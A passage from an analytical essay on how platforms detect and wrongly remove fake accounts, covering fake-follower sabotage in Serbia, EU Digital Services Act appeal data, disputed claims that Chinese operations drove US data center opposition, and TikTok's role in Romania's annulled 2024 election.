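Opponents can also trigger the filters deliberately. Mass reporting is the older method, and Meta removed the Vietnamese network that used it against government critics. A newer method is to send an account fake followers. In Serbia, accounts belonging to protesting students quickly gained thousands of followers in November 2025, and Instagram then suspended several of them. In January 2026 it suspended about twenty accounts of news outlets, journalists and civil society groups. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram Sabotage* draws on testimony from twenty people with suspended accounts. The fake followers typically began arriving on Friday evenings, when the platform and the victims would be slowest to respond, and at one point a third of the followers of the news site Nova.rs were based in India.

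The Serbian researchers say nobody has conclusively documented how the trick works. One organization lost its account without a surge in followers, and one outlet had a surge but kept its account. Still, most of those affected got their accounts back promptly once they reached a human reviewer.

The remedy in these cases was always to look at the context, which anyone could have found in the news. Platforms could check it before acting. If an established account with a public history suddenly becomes busy on the day of a demonstration, the software could limit its posting rate and alert a human moderator instead of hiding the account. This would leave some spam up for an extra hour. Unsolicited followers should count for almost nothing against an account, because anyone can buy them for someone else.

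### What each mistake costs

A genuine user removed by mistake loses the chance to speak at that moment, and restoring her account later does not give it back. She may also lose an audience that took years to build and, in some cases, a record of events. Syrian activists complained in 2020 that Facebook had removed thousands of accounts and Pages that had documented war crimes since 2011. They suspected that Facebook had applied its rules against terrorist content, but removal under any other rule would have lost the same footage.

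Many of the Tunisians who lost accounts told Access Now that they were reluctant to start again because they no longer trusted Facebook. To Chinese users, a suspension days before June 4 looked like the work of the police who had already forced people to delete their accounts. How many others stopped posting as a result is hard to measure, since people who decide not to post leave no trace.

Leaving fake accounts alone also hurts dissidents. In June 2020, a year after it suspended the Chinese critics, Twitter removed 23,750 core accounts of a Chinese campaign about the Hong Kong protests and the coronavirus, and about 150,000 more meant to boost it, according to The New York Times' *Twitter Removes Chinese Misinformation Campaign*. Real Hong Kong protesters had to compete with the campaign for attention, and anyone who had seen a few of the fake accounts had a reason to doubt the real ones.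 In Serbia, someone probably used fake accounts to attack the activists.

IWatch had dealt with both kinds of harm. UReputation had worked to help the presidential candidate Nabil Karoui, who had used his media network to defame IWatch and harass its leaders' families. When IWatch learned that some of the people it had defended had worked for the firm, its president wrote that the group was not proud to recover the accounts of people who had deceived voters. IWatch then stopped answering the DJ, who said he had no connection with the firm. This was understandable, but it left him with nobody to speak for him.

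Much of the harm in these cases came from delay and silence, which a platform can reduce. Faster restoration makes a wrongful removal less harmful, so under the cost rule a platform can act on a lower probability of fakery. In October 2026 Meta told Brazil's electoral court that humans would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The No Kings Coalition asked for a one-hour limit covering all election-related enforcement. A small peace campaign would need such a promise more than a presidential campaign does, because it has no press office.

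### How often platforms admit to being wrong

In January 2025 Meta said that it had been removing too much. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, at a time when it was removing millions of items a day. Even at two million a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 daily mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) notes that the estimate left out action against large-scale spam attacks. It may therefore miss mistakes like those involving the farmers' Page, which Facebook took for spam, and No Kings, which Meta took for bot traffic.

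Meta later said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. Part of the reduction presumably came from enforcing less, since Meta had decided to wait for user reports before acting on less serious violations.

Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. Meta said it had wrongly removed fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of published content. It also reported accuracy of around 90 percent for its removals that quarter. Both figures can be true because most content is never at risk of removal. The relevant figure for someone whose post was removed is the share of removals that were wrong.

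Software now makes more of these decisions. Wallace reports that by June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that Meta said the models made 13 percent fewer errors. If humans were wrong ten times in a hundred, the models would be wrong about nine times. That is a modest improvement, and a model that reviews millions of cases could repeat the same error across all of them. X had a failure of this sort in March 2026, when a bug in a new spam filter falsely flagged accounts for about 12 hours (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

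### Notice and appeal in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights that the Tunisians did not have. Four of its articles matter most here.

Article 15 requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation, including the number of complaints, how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 17 requires a platform that removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts and rule behind the decision, whether the platform used automation, and how to challenge the decision. This requirement doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a platform that mistakes a campaign for commercial spam may think it doesn't have to give reasons.

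Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court. These rules don't cover users in Serbia, which is only a candidate for EU membership, and press freedom groups have asked Meta to apply the same standards there.

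*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in the Act's first two years, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30 percent.

The independent bodies side with users even more often. One of them, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Another, Appeals Centre Europe, issued more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. It could examine the disputed content in only about 3,000 of them, and it sided with the user in 59 percent of those. In the other 7,000 or so, it found for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. Including the defaults would raise users' success rate to nearly 90 percent,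 but a default shows only that the platform failed to defend its decision.

The data are weakest for account suspensions. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply what the Centre needs in the vast majority of these cases. The 59 percent figure therefore provides very little information about activists removed by mistake.

A platform's reversal rate can be higher than its true error rate, even when most of its mistakes go uncorrected. Suppose a platform disables 1,000 accounts, 100 of which are genuine. Thirty of the genuine owners appeal, as do 20 operators of inauthentic accounts, and the platform restores 20 genuine accounts. It would report 20 reversals from 50 appeals, a rate of 40 percent, although only 10 percent of the removals were mistakes and it corrected only a fifth of those.

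People have many reasons not to appeal. Facebook told the Tunisians that its decision was final, and it rejected some who sent identity documents. An exile may not want to send her passport to a company. By the time an answer arrives, the demonstration or the vote may be over. Some corrections may also not appear in the statistics, as when a journalist's editor calls the company. To know its error rate, a platform would have to review a random sample of its removals, including those that nobody contested.

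### How much evidence to show

Platforms keep their detection signals out of takedown reports so that operators can't learn from them, and the same concern applies to notices sent to users. A contractor with hundreds of accounts could compare its notices and work out which precaution had failed. Some evidence could also identify other people, such as someone who filed a report or the owner of a connected account.

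A user who doesn't know the accusation can't answer it. Until they read about UReputation in the news, the Tunisian artists had no way to show that they had never worked for the firm. Secrecy also protects the platform's mistakes from challenge. Meta's first explanation of the No Kings suspension lasted less than a day once the coalition could dispute it. Operators of fake accounts can learn a good deal without being told, by opening accounts, varying their behavior and seeing which ones survive, but an ordinary user with one account can't.

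Different pieces of information carry very different risks.

| Information in the notice | What a genuine user could do with it | What an operator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The rule, and whether software made the decision | Choose the right grounds for an appeal | Almost nothing |
| The claim about her that the platform thinks is false | Offer proof of it | Which persona failed |
| The network the platform thinks she belongs to | Deny or explain the connection | That the platform has found the network |
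| The type of signal, such as a shared device or rapid reading | Explain a shared office or an AI tool | What to change next time |
| The exact threshold or technical pattern | Very little more | How to stay just below it |

Almost every notice about an individual account should include the first three rows, perhaps after a short delay if an investigation is still going on. The last row can stay secret. The type of signal is the hard case, though Meta published it about No Kings within a day, including the fourfold rate, when public pressure was strong enough. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created and funds, similarly said in a 2026 decision about disabled accounts that users should get detailed reasons and be told of any part that automation or a government request had played.

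For the rest, the platform can show the evidence to an independent reviewer who keeps it confidential. The reviewer could check whether a shared login involved this user's account or only that of a friend of a friend. Europe's dispute bodies could do this, but platforms often fail to send them even the user's own posts.

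## Opposition to US data centers, 2026

The Indian farmers and the No Kings organizers lost their accounts because of a software mistake. In 2026, investors and politicians made a different kind of mistake when they told the public that Americans who opposed new data centers were working for China. Data centers are the warehouses of computers that AI companies use to train and run their systems. Some Chinese operators had set up fake accounts to criticize data centers, which made the accusation easier to believe.

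Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center where they live, while 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant. Seventy-five percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center, as Roth notes in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026). A University of Pennsylvania survey put local opposition at 61 percent in early August, up from 49 percent in February and March, according to Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). That earlier figure is 22 points below Gallup's, so the wording of the question probably matters a lot, and the rise within the Pennsylvania survey is more informative than either poll's total.

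### An investor accuses his opponents

One of the largest projects was Stratos, a 40,000-acre site in Box Elder County, Utah. Its best-known investor is Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian businessman who appears on "Shark Tank". Hundreds of people demonstrated against the project in Tremonton on May 4, and hundreds more gathered at the state capitol the following week, according to KSL's *Data center proponent steps back from China charges*.

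On May 11, O'Leary told Fox News that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He identified them as Alliance for a Better Utah, a left-leaning nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consulting firm that works for Democratic candidates. He also named several current and former employees.

O'Leary published no evidence for this. Platforms can see the IP addresses of people who comment on their sites, but an investor normally can't. Even if he had obtained them, a Utah resident would be expected to have a Utah address. He also claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had funneled millions of dollars to the opposition. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in other years of the past decade.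 Tax documents can't rule out a secret payment to an individual, but they make his claim hard to believe. The group replied with a statement titled *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*.

On June 25, more than six weeks after the interview, O'Leary wrote that he had no evidence tying the two groups to China. On July 15 the groups and their founders, Joshua Kanter and Gabrielle Finlayson, sued him and Fox News for defamation, alleging serious damage to their reputations and finances. In their complaint, *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O'Leary* (2026), they quote him as saying there was "no question about it". Fox apologized, but both defendants plan to contest the suit, according to KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News*. O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

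### The accusation reaches Washington

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that opposition to data centers was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". That month the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, published a report alleging that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and Chinese-backed American leftists were working together against them. Several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese funding.

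On June 4, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and two White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence in the data center debate. They cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. The estimate measures the opposition's effect but doesn't help show who was behind it. The following week, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate influence "led by the Chinese Communist Party".

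According to WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, O'Leary used a graphic from the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report in one of his videos, and the House Republicans referred to the same report in their letter. The investor and the congressional committee therefore relied partly on the same thin source, though they may look independent.

An FBI inquiry could settle questions that outside researchers can't, because investigators can demand bank records. It would be much fairer to start from a suspicious payment than from a list of groups that had opposed a project, because using the list would put people under investigation for their opinions.

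### Data Center Bandwagon

On June 10, the day Cotton wrote to the attorney general, OpenAI published evidence of a real operation in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had produced comments and images about data centers, and it named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon".

The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, and connected through VPNs because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. None of this would be enough by itself to show coordinated inauthentic behavior, since a Chinese student in Ohio might also write to ChatGPT in Chinese and ask for help with an English post.

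Other requests are much harder to explain innocently. The users uploaded a work report on building accounts that platforms would not detect, and had ChatGPT edit other work reports. They planned backup accounts and kept their accounts' activity separate to hide the coordination. They also asked for code to automate logins and for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", though the models refused to write inflammatory attacks on him. OpenAI concluded that the operators were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients.

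The posts were mostly about electricity bills. PJM, the organization that runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years. Its auction for 2027/2028 reached the price cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. The operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about these prices, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, and for comments blaming data centers. Fake accounts then posted the results on X, alongside links to genuine news stories. The deception was about who was speaking, since a well-informed resident could have read the same stories and written much the same thing.

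### How far the posts spread

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, devised in 2020 by Ben Nimmo, who now leads the company's threat investigations. The scale measures how far an operation's material travels from the accounts that first posted it, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Category | Spread |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the community where the operators posted |
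| Two | Several platforms without spreading further on any of them, or one platform with wider spread |
| Three | Wider spread on several platforms, but not into mainstream media |
| Four | Mainstream media pick up the material |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

In the same report, OpenAI rated a second Chinese campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", which criticized US trade and technology policy, as Category One. It did not publish a category for Data Center Bandwagon, and said only that it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout". Category Two would fit because OpenAI says the operators posted on multiple platforms, although its published examples all come from X. Nimmo told reporters that the operation had not created the debate, which "existed already".

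### X's 200,000 accounts

On August 27, X announced it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts and had found 200 among them posting about AI and energy. These 200 claimed that data centers were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid, and some posted AI-generated cartoons of data center owners getting rich. X didn't call any of these claims false, and it described the debate as legitimate.

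TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not identify the accounts or their operators, explain why it suspected China, say how many people saw the posts, or describe what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. If one account in a thousand belonged to a genuine person, X would have taken down the accounts of 200 real people, and outsiders would have no way to find them.

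Darren Linvill, who co-directs a research center on online disinformation at Clemson University, checked part of the announcement. His center keeps data from suspended X accounts, and he searched it for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had received no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended the accounts before they could gain followers, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Some of the posts in X's screenshots had also appeared in OpenAI's June report.

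X therefore seems to have announced in August something it had partly dealt with months earlier. Its announcement received 3.2 million views, so it probably showed the cartoons to far more people than the fake accounts had. However, Linvill's search relied on one hashtag, and the remaining accounts among the 200 may have reached more people.

### Whether to believe OpenAI

OpenAI needs data centers and is having them built, so opposition to them threatens its business. A finding that foreign operators are stirring up some of that opposition is convenient for the company. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that depend on data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

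There are still good reasons to accept OpenAI's central finding. Linvill, who works for a university, had archived posts that matched the campaign. Graphika separately linked 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, the long-running Chinese propaganda effort, and found them posting about AI and data centers, according to *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). OpenAI also reported that the campaign had failed and that the debate was genuine, though the opposite conclusions would have been more useful for discrediting its critics.

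The link to provincial government clients is harder to check. It depends on prompts and documents that only OpenAI holds.

### State media and Bangladeshi content farms

Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online threats, described a broader pattern in *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026). Between January and June 2026 it counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media, about four a day. It also found covert operations and large numbers of AI-generated posts. It acknowledged that the local opposition was real and that foreign states "did not create this grievance".

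Some of these findings bear much less on American opinion than others. The most clearly fabricated stories came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that imitated the technology sites TechCrunch and Gizmodo. One of them predicted a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days beneath a data center in Armenia rather than the United States.

Some of the AI-generated posts came from Facebook pages that people in Bangladesh ran under names like "Life in Oklahoma". Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes one, "Indiana Life", with 44,000 followers, and 404 Media found hundreds of similar pages. Graphika analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that the pages may exist only to make money. That is probably right, since data centers were a popular subject and provocative pictures of cornfields attract clicks. The pages mislead readers about being local, which a platform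 may punish, but nobody has tied them to a government. Their audience was much larger than that of the Chinese accounts in Linvill's archive.

Alethea warned in the original version of its analysis that the foreign activity, "left unchecked", could lead to stalled permits and radicalized opposition. When the writer Grayson Richards asked about impact, the company replied, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact." Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, objects that the warning goes further than the findings. The criticism is fair, since residents were already stalling permits without foreign help and Alethea would have needed to show that the foreign posts had an additional effect.

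Richards also objects to grouping different kinds of information together. He considers most of Alethea's examples neither false nor misleading. Pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal footage of data centers that PBS had aired, and Chinese outlets repackaged reporting by Reuters and The New York Times, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea agreed that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they don't need to.

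Posting accurate content doesn't excuse running a covert account, but openly labeled state media aren't covert. A count that combines the two is a poor measure of how much deception took place.

### Grading four claims

Much of the confusion came from using evidence for one claim to support another. After X's announcement, for example, Axios put "secretly fueling" in the headline of Walker's article, although X had given no sign that the accounts influenced anyone. The article itself described the opposition as very real.

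| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts posed as Americans and criticized data centers | OpenAI's records, X's investigation, Linvill's archive, Graphika's 119 accounts | Strong |
| A state directs the accounts | OpenAI's finding about provincial government clients | Moderate for a contractor with government clients, weak for an order from Beijing |
| The accounts changed public opinion | Nobody has measured an effect, and the posts that outsiders could check had almost no engagement | Very weak |
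| The opposition is not genuine | O'Leary's withdrawn accusation and unproven claims about funding | Contradicted by polls, protests and officials of both parties |

The evidence of state direction is better than for most networks that platforms call "Chinese", because the operators discussed their work with ChatGPT and also targeted a dissident whom Chinese police have an interest in silencing. But a provincial client may have asked only for criticism of America in general and let the contractor choose the subject. Owen (2026), in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, argues that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party have aggressively amplified opposition while Beijing subsidizes its own data centers. China does have a motive, but that doesn't show that its government gave an order. Linvill said in June that his center hadn't found much, and that China tends to care more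 about what Americans think of China than about their local disputes.

The dates make it unlikely that the accounts in Linvill's archive changed public opinion. They posted in January, before the first Pennsylvania survey, and opposition rose 12 points after that survey. The demonstrations in Utah came four months after the posts. Other fake accounts may have been active later, and Linvill said he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers, so the grade is "very weak" rather than "disproved".

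Plenty of direct evidence shows that the opposition is genuine. Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told Fortune (2026) that anyone who doubted it should attend a town hall or city council meeting. By August, according to TNW, protests had reached 42 states and local governments had passed more than 500 moratoriums. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, froze data center construction that month. He said China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted because of his constituents.

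Sincere opponents can still be wrong about some things. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley thinks many of the alarming statistics about data centers are misleading. He says he can always trace them to American sources, including careless newspaper reporting. A moderator looking for fake accounts has no reason to judge whether data centers raise bills.

### Residents who make the same point

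If a platform trains a classifier to distinguish the 200 accounts' posts from those of random users, the classifier will mostly learn to recognize the topic, as the war critic's score showed. Even a better comparison group would not solve the main problem, which is that the operators copied what residents were already saying.

Suppose a million genuine American accounts post about data centers, 61 percent of them oppose new ones, as in the Pennsylvania survey, and half of those opponents blame data centers for higher electricity bills. If the classifier flags everyone who makes that complaint, it will catch all 200 fake accounts along with 305,000 genuine ones, and only about one flagged account in 1,500 will be fake.

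The platform could look for something more specific, such as a complaint about bills that links to a news story on the capacity auction. If one in a hundred of the complaining residents posted such a link, the classifier would flag 3,050 genuine people and the 200 fakes, for a precision of about 6 percent. It would flag many of the best-informed critics, such as those who read the local paper and follow the grid operator's prices. Nearly all the errors would fall on one side of the debate, because supporters of data centers rarely complain that the centers raise bills.

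Searching for the hashtag "capacityauction" worked well for Linvill because he searched an archive of accounts that X had already suspended. On live accounts, the same search would also find energy analysts, reporters and a few residents who had looked up the term. AI-generated cartoons have the same weakness as a signal, since real people share the pictures from the Bangladeshi pages, and some presumably make their own.

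X's announcement could easily encourage this mistake because it described the 200 accounts almost entirely by what they had posted. Another platform that wanted to act on it would have no account names or technical signs to compare, only a list of opinions. An AI moderator with that list in its prompt might well treat a complaint about electricity bills as a warning sign.

Treating agreement with a state's themes as a link to that state was the mistake behind Hamilton 68, and it would be a mistake here too. After OpenAI published its report, the pro-Kremlin Telegram channel Rybar dismissed it and called the opposition "organic", according to Alethea. Rybar had its own reasons for saying so, but the polls support the claim. A moderator that treated agreement with Rybar as suspicious would have to flag Governor Abbott, and perhaps Linvill.

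### Removing the 200

The safest way to remove the fake accounts is to establish who controls them before looking at what they posted. X says it worked in this order, finding the farm first and then the 200 accounts within it. It hasn't said how it found the farm, but it could have used shared devices, login records, phone numbers or automation software. Once X has good evidence that one operator controls an account under a false identity, it should remove the account regardless of what the account posts. If X removed only the 200 accounts that criticized data centers and left others in the same farm that posted about something else, it would be using a rule against fake accounts to suppress an opinion.

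OpenAI could help match its records to particular X accounts, since it knows what ChatGPT wrote for the banned users and when, and X knows which accounts posted that text and when. If an account repeatedly posts long, distinctive comments within minutes of ChatGPT producing them, its owner is almost certainly part of the operation. A single short match would prove little, because plenty of people might write that their electric bill has doubled. An account could also match because its owner copied a comment days after it appeared on X, so the moderator should check which account posted it first.

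X can then look for more accounts by following technical connections from the ones it has confirmed. It shouldn't follow the hashtag, the news links or the wording, since those lead to residents. It also shouldn't block the newspaper's links or reduce the hashtag's reach. If a resident reposted one of the cartoons, X could tell her that a fake account made it and leave her account and comments alone.

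Public hearings offer an unusually good test of such a system. Hundreds of people have argued against data centers in person, under their own names, in front of local officials. With the consent of some of them, a platform could run its detector on their accounts before using it on anyone else, and any account it flagged would be a known false positive. A detector that flagged several of these people would not be ready to use, even if it caught all of the 200 accounts.

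Meta should decide what to do about the Bangladeshi pages separately. It could show where the pages are managed from, stop paying them, or remove them for pretending to be local, without claiming that a government was involved. The 44,000 followers of "Indiana Life" have done nothing wrong.

A platform has good reason to remove the Chinese accounts even if nobody read their posts about electricity, because the accounts may still be a serious threat to Chinese dissidents. The people behind Data Center Bandwagon also tried to harass Li Ying and other Chinese critics. Linvill says that Spamouflage is bad at imitating Americans but more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts often attack members of the Chinese diaspora (Tang, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, 2026).

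## Romania's annulled election

Claims about fake accounts had more serious consequences in Romania than in the United States, where they damaged reputations and led politicians to call for investigations. On December 6, 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in which about nine million people had already voted. The court relied on intelligence about how one candidate had been promoted on TikTok.

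### Twelve days

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with no party, came first in the opening round on November 24 with 22.94 percent of the vote, far above his polling. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, another critic of the political establishment, in a runoff on December 8.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania* (2025) sets out what happened next. On November 28 the Supreme Council of National Defence announced that one candidate, plainly Georgescu, had received massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok. On December 2, after a recount, the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. On December 4 President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes that the council had discussed. On December 6 the Constitutional Court reopened the matter on its own initiative and unanimously canceled the whole election, including runoff votes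 already cast.

Georgescu tried to run again, but in March 2025 the electoral bureau rejected his candidacy and the Constitutional Court upheld the rejection, although he had not been convicted of any crime. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the new election that May against George Simion, the leader of the nationalist party AUR.

Georgescu also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his application inadmissible, mainly because the European Convention's right to free elections covers elections to legislatures, not to the Romanian presidency. The judges therefore never decided whether the annulment was justified.

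### What the judges found

The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) gives three grounds for annulling the election. First, the judges held that one candidate's aggressive promotion had evaded election law and exploited social media algorithms, and that his materials lacked the labels required for election advertising. Second, they held that candidates had lost their equal chances, because heavy exposure for one reduced the others' exposure online in direct proportion. Third, the candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which contradicted the intelligence notes and which the judges thought implausible for a campaign of that size.

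The ruling never names Georgescu or Russia. The judges came closest to mentioning Russia when they said generally that neither states nor anyone else should interfere in elections through propaganda campaigns, but they did not find that a state had done so. Green European Journal and many other outlets nevertheless describe the ruling as based on a coordinated foreign operation. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, also inferred that the judges had apparently identified an external attack, because they invoked national sovereignty and some of the notes came from the foreign intelligence service.

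The judges did not estimate how many votes the promotion changed, and they did not discuss a milder remedy.

In Marinescu's (2024) translation in *CCR*, the judges required parties and "their supporters or sympathizers" to be transparent about their use of digital technologies. Read broadly, this could cover a retired teacher who doesn't disclose that she used an AI tool to edit a video for her favorite candidate. The judges probably had organized promotion in mind, but they did not define the limits of this duty.

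### The evidence side by side

*Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of the evidence, drawing on prosecutors' documents and on Romanian and French reporting. Some of the findings below came out only after the court ruled.

| Who reported it | What they alleged or found | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services, December 2024 | Fake accounts, activists organized on Telegram and Discord, paid influencers, foreign financing | Who the foreign financier was |
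| TikTok, removals in November and December 2024 | A network of 78 accounts, then one of 27,217 run through a seller of fake engagement | Who paid the seller |
| TikTok, to the European Commission | No coordinated network promoting Georgescu | How this fits with the row above |
| Prosecutors, 2025 | A Romanian businessman paid 265 people to influence their votes | How many votes changed, and where else his money went |
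| Romanian tax authority and journalists | A rival party's influencer campaign ended up helping Georgescu | Who altered it |
| Prosecutors, September 2025 | Russian-linked companies built a large online network and turned it toward Georgescu | Any effect on the result |

According to Meilă's *Constitutional Court of Romania annuls entire electoral process in presidential elections* (2024), the intelligence notes also contained allegations of about a million euros in TikTok spending, a state-sponsored cyber actor, and Russian "hybrid" actions, a mix of methods such as sabotage, hacking and propaganda. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the notes about Russia's role. *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, described Georgescu's campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" and then, a few lines later, called the case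 proof that Russia was able and willing to interfere. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". Elefteriu's reading was closer to what had been published at the time, but it does not cover the later findings.

### A thousand likes for three euros

Fake accounts certainly took part. TikTok said that the 27,217 accounts promoted both Georgescu and AUR, and that they relied more on comments than on videos. Together they had 70,800 followers, an average of fewer than three each. Prosecutors describe two networks. One had more than 20,000 accounts, created in 2022 and 2023, that posted over 2.1 million comments, or roughly 100 each. The other had 25,000 accounts and became very active two weeks before the vote. The network TikTok reported may be one of these or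 overlap with both, but the similar sizes don't establish either.

The first network's computers had Turkish IP addresses. Its operators had registered the accounts through rambler.ru, a Russian email service, with addresses that began "ushakov" or "aleksandrov" and continued with five random characters. The pattern is strong evidence that one piece of software created the accounts, but weak evidence that the Russian state did, since anyone who needs 20,000 mailboxes will look for a service that allows automatic registration. Twitter had already made a similar mistake when it attributed Venezuelan accounts to Russia partly because they shared a phone provider.

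Šlerka's newsroom tested a website belonging to Social Freak, a company that prosecutors linked to the campaign. The journalists ordered 1,000 likes for a cat video, paid less than three euros and received the likes within ten minutes. The site charged just over 1,700 euros for 100,000 followers.

At that price, buying all of the roughly 520,000 TikTok followers that Georgescu gained in November 2024 would have cost about 9,000 euros. He probably didn't buy them all, and many must have arrived in the week after his surprise win. But even a large number of bought followers is little evidence of who bought them, because a state, a devoted fan with some savings, or an opponent hoping to get the candidate suspended could pay that sum. Someone apparently used this last tactic against student activists in Serbia.

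Bought engagement proves that someone deliberately inflated an account's popularity. An investigator needs the seller's order or payment records to identify the buyer. Until then, a platform can delete the bought likes and the accounts that delivered them, and leave the candidate's account alone.

Bought engagement also does not show that the rest of the audience was fake. Georgescu's main hashtags had 1.4 billion views by the end of November and gained another 1.7 billion between December 6 and January 27, much of it presumably after TikTok had removed the 27,217 accounts. News of the annulment must explain many of those later views, and other fake accounts may have survived, but real people were plainly watching.

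From September to December 2024, TikTok by its own count prevented or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes and deleted 266,000 fake accounts in Romania. These totals cover every subject, so some of the likes probably had nothing to do with the election.

### Two statements from TikTok

TikTok's removal of the 27,217 accounts seems to contradict its statement to the Commission that it had found no coordinated network promoting Georgescu. The dates may explain this. TikTok removed the network in December 2024 and, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), disclosed it in a report published in 2025. If TikTok wrote to the Commission in the first days of December, its investigators may not have finished their work by then.

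If TikTok wrote the denial later, the two statements can both be true only if the denial was narrower than it sounds. TikTok might have meant that it had found no network run by Georgescu's campaign, or that it had not found the particular network described in the intelligence notes. A company that sells comments to anyone could promote a candidate without belonging to his campaign. The record does not settle which explanation is right, because press coverage of the dispute mostly omits the date and full wording of the denial.

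When a platform announces that it has removed a network "promoting" a candidate, many people will treat that as evidence against the candidate. TikTok named the beneficiaries and described the seller as a fake-engagement provider, but it did not say whether it had looked for the buyer. Stating that it had found no link to the campaign, or had not been able to check, would have prevented much of the argument.

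### Who paid whom

Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, is the best-documented sponsor. Prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery. They say he sent $879,521 in TikTok gifts and smaller amounts through the payment app Revolut, for a total of a little under a million dollars, close to the figure in the intelligence notes. Viewers buy TikTok gifts with money, and creators can convert them into cash. TikTok keeps 50 to 70 percent of a gift's value, so the recipients got much less.

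The messages on Peșchir's phone are ambiguous in places. One man offered to gather at least 3,000 votes and asked for 6,000 in an unspecified currency. Peșchir told him that he didn't want it to look as if he was buying him, and that the man should go ahead if he sincerely believed in the candidate. Peșchir could have been a briber covering himself, or a rich enthusiast rewarding people who already agreed with him. Prosecutors count payments up to January 31, 2025, and the last of these can't have changed a vote in November 2024.

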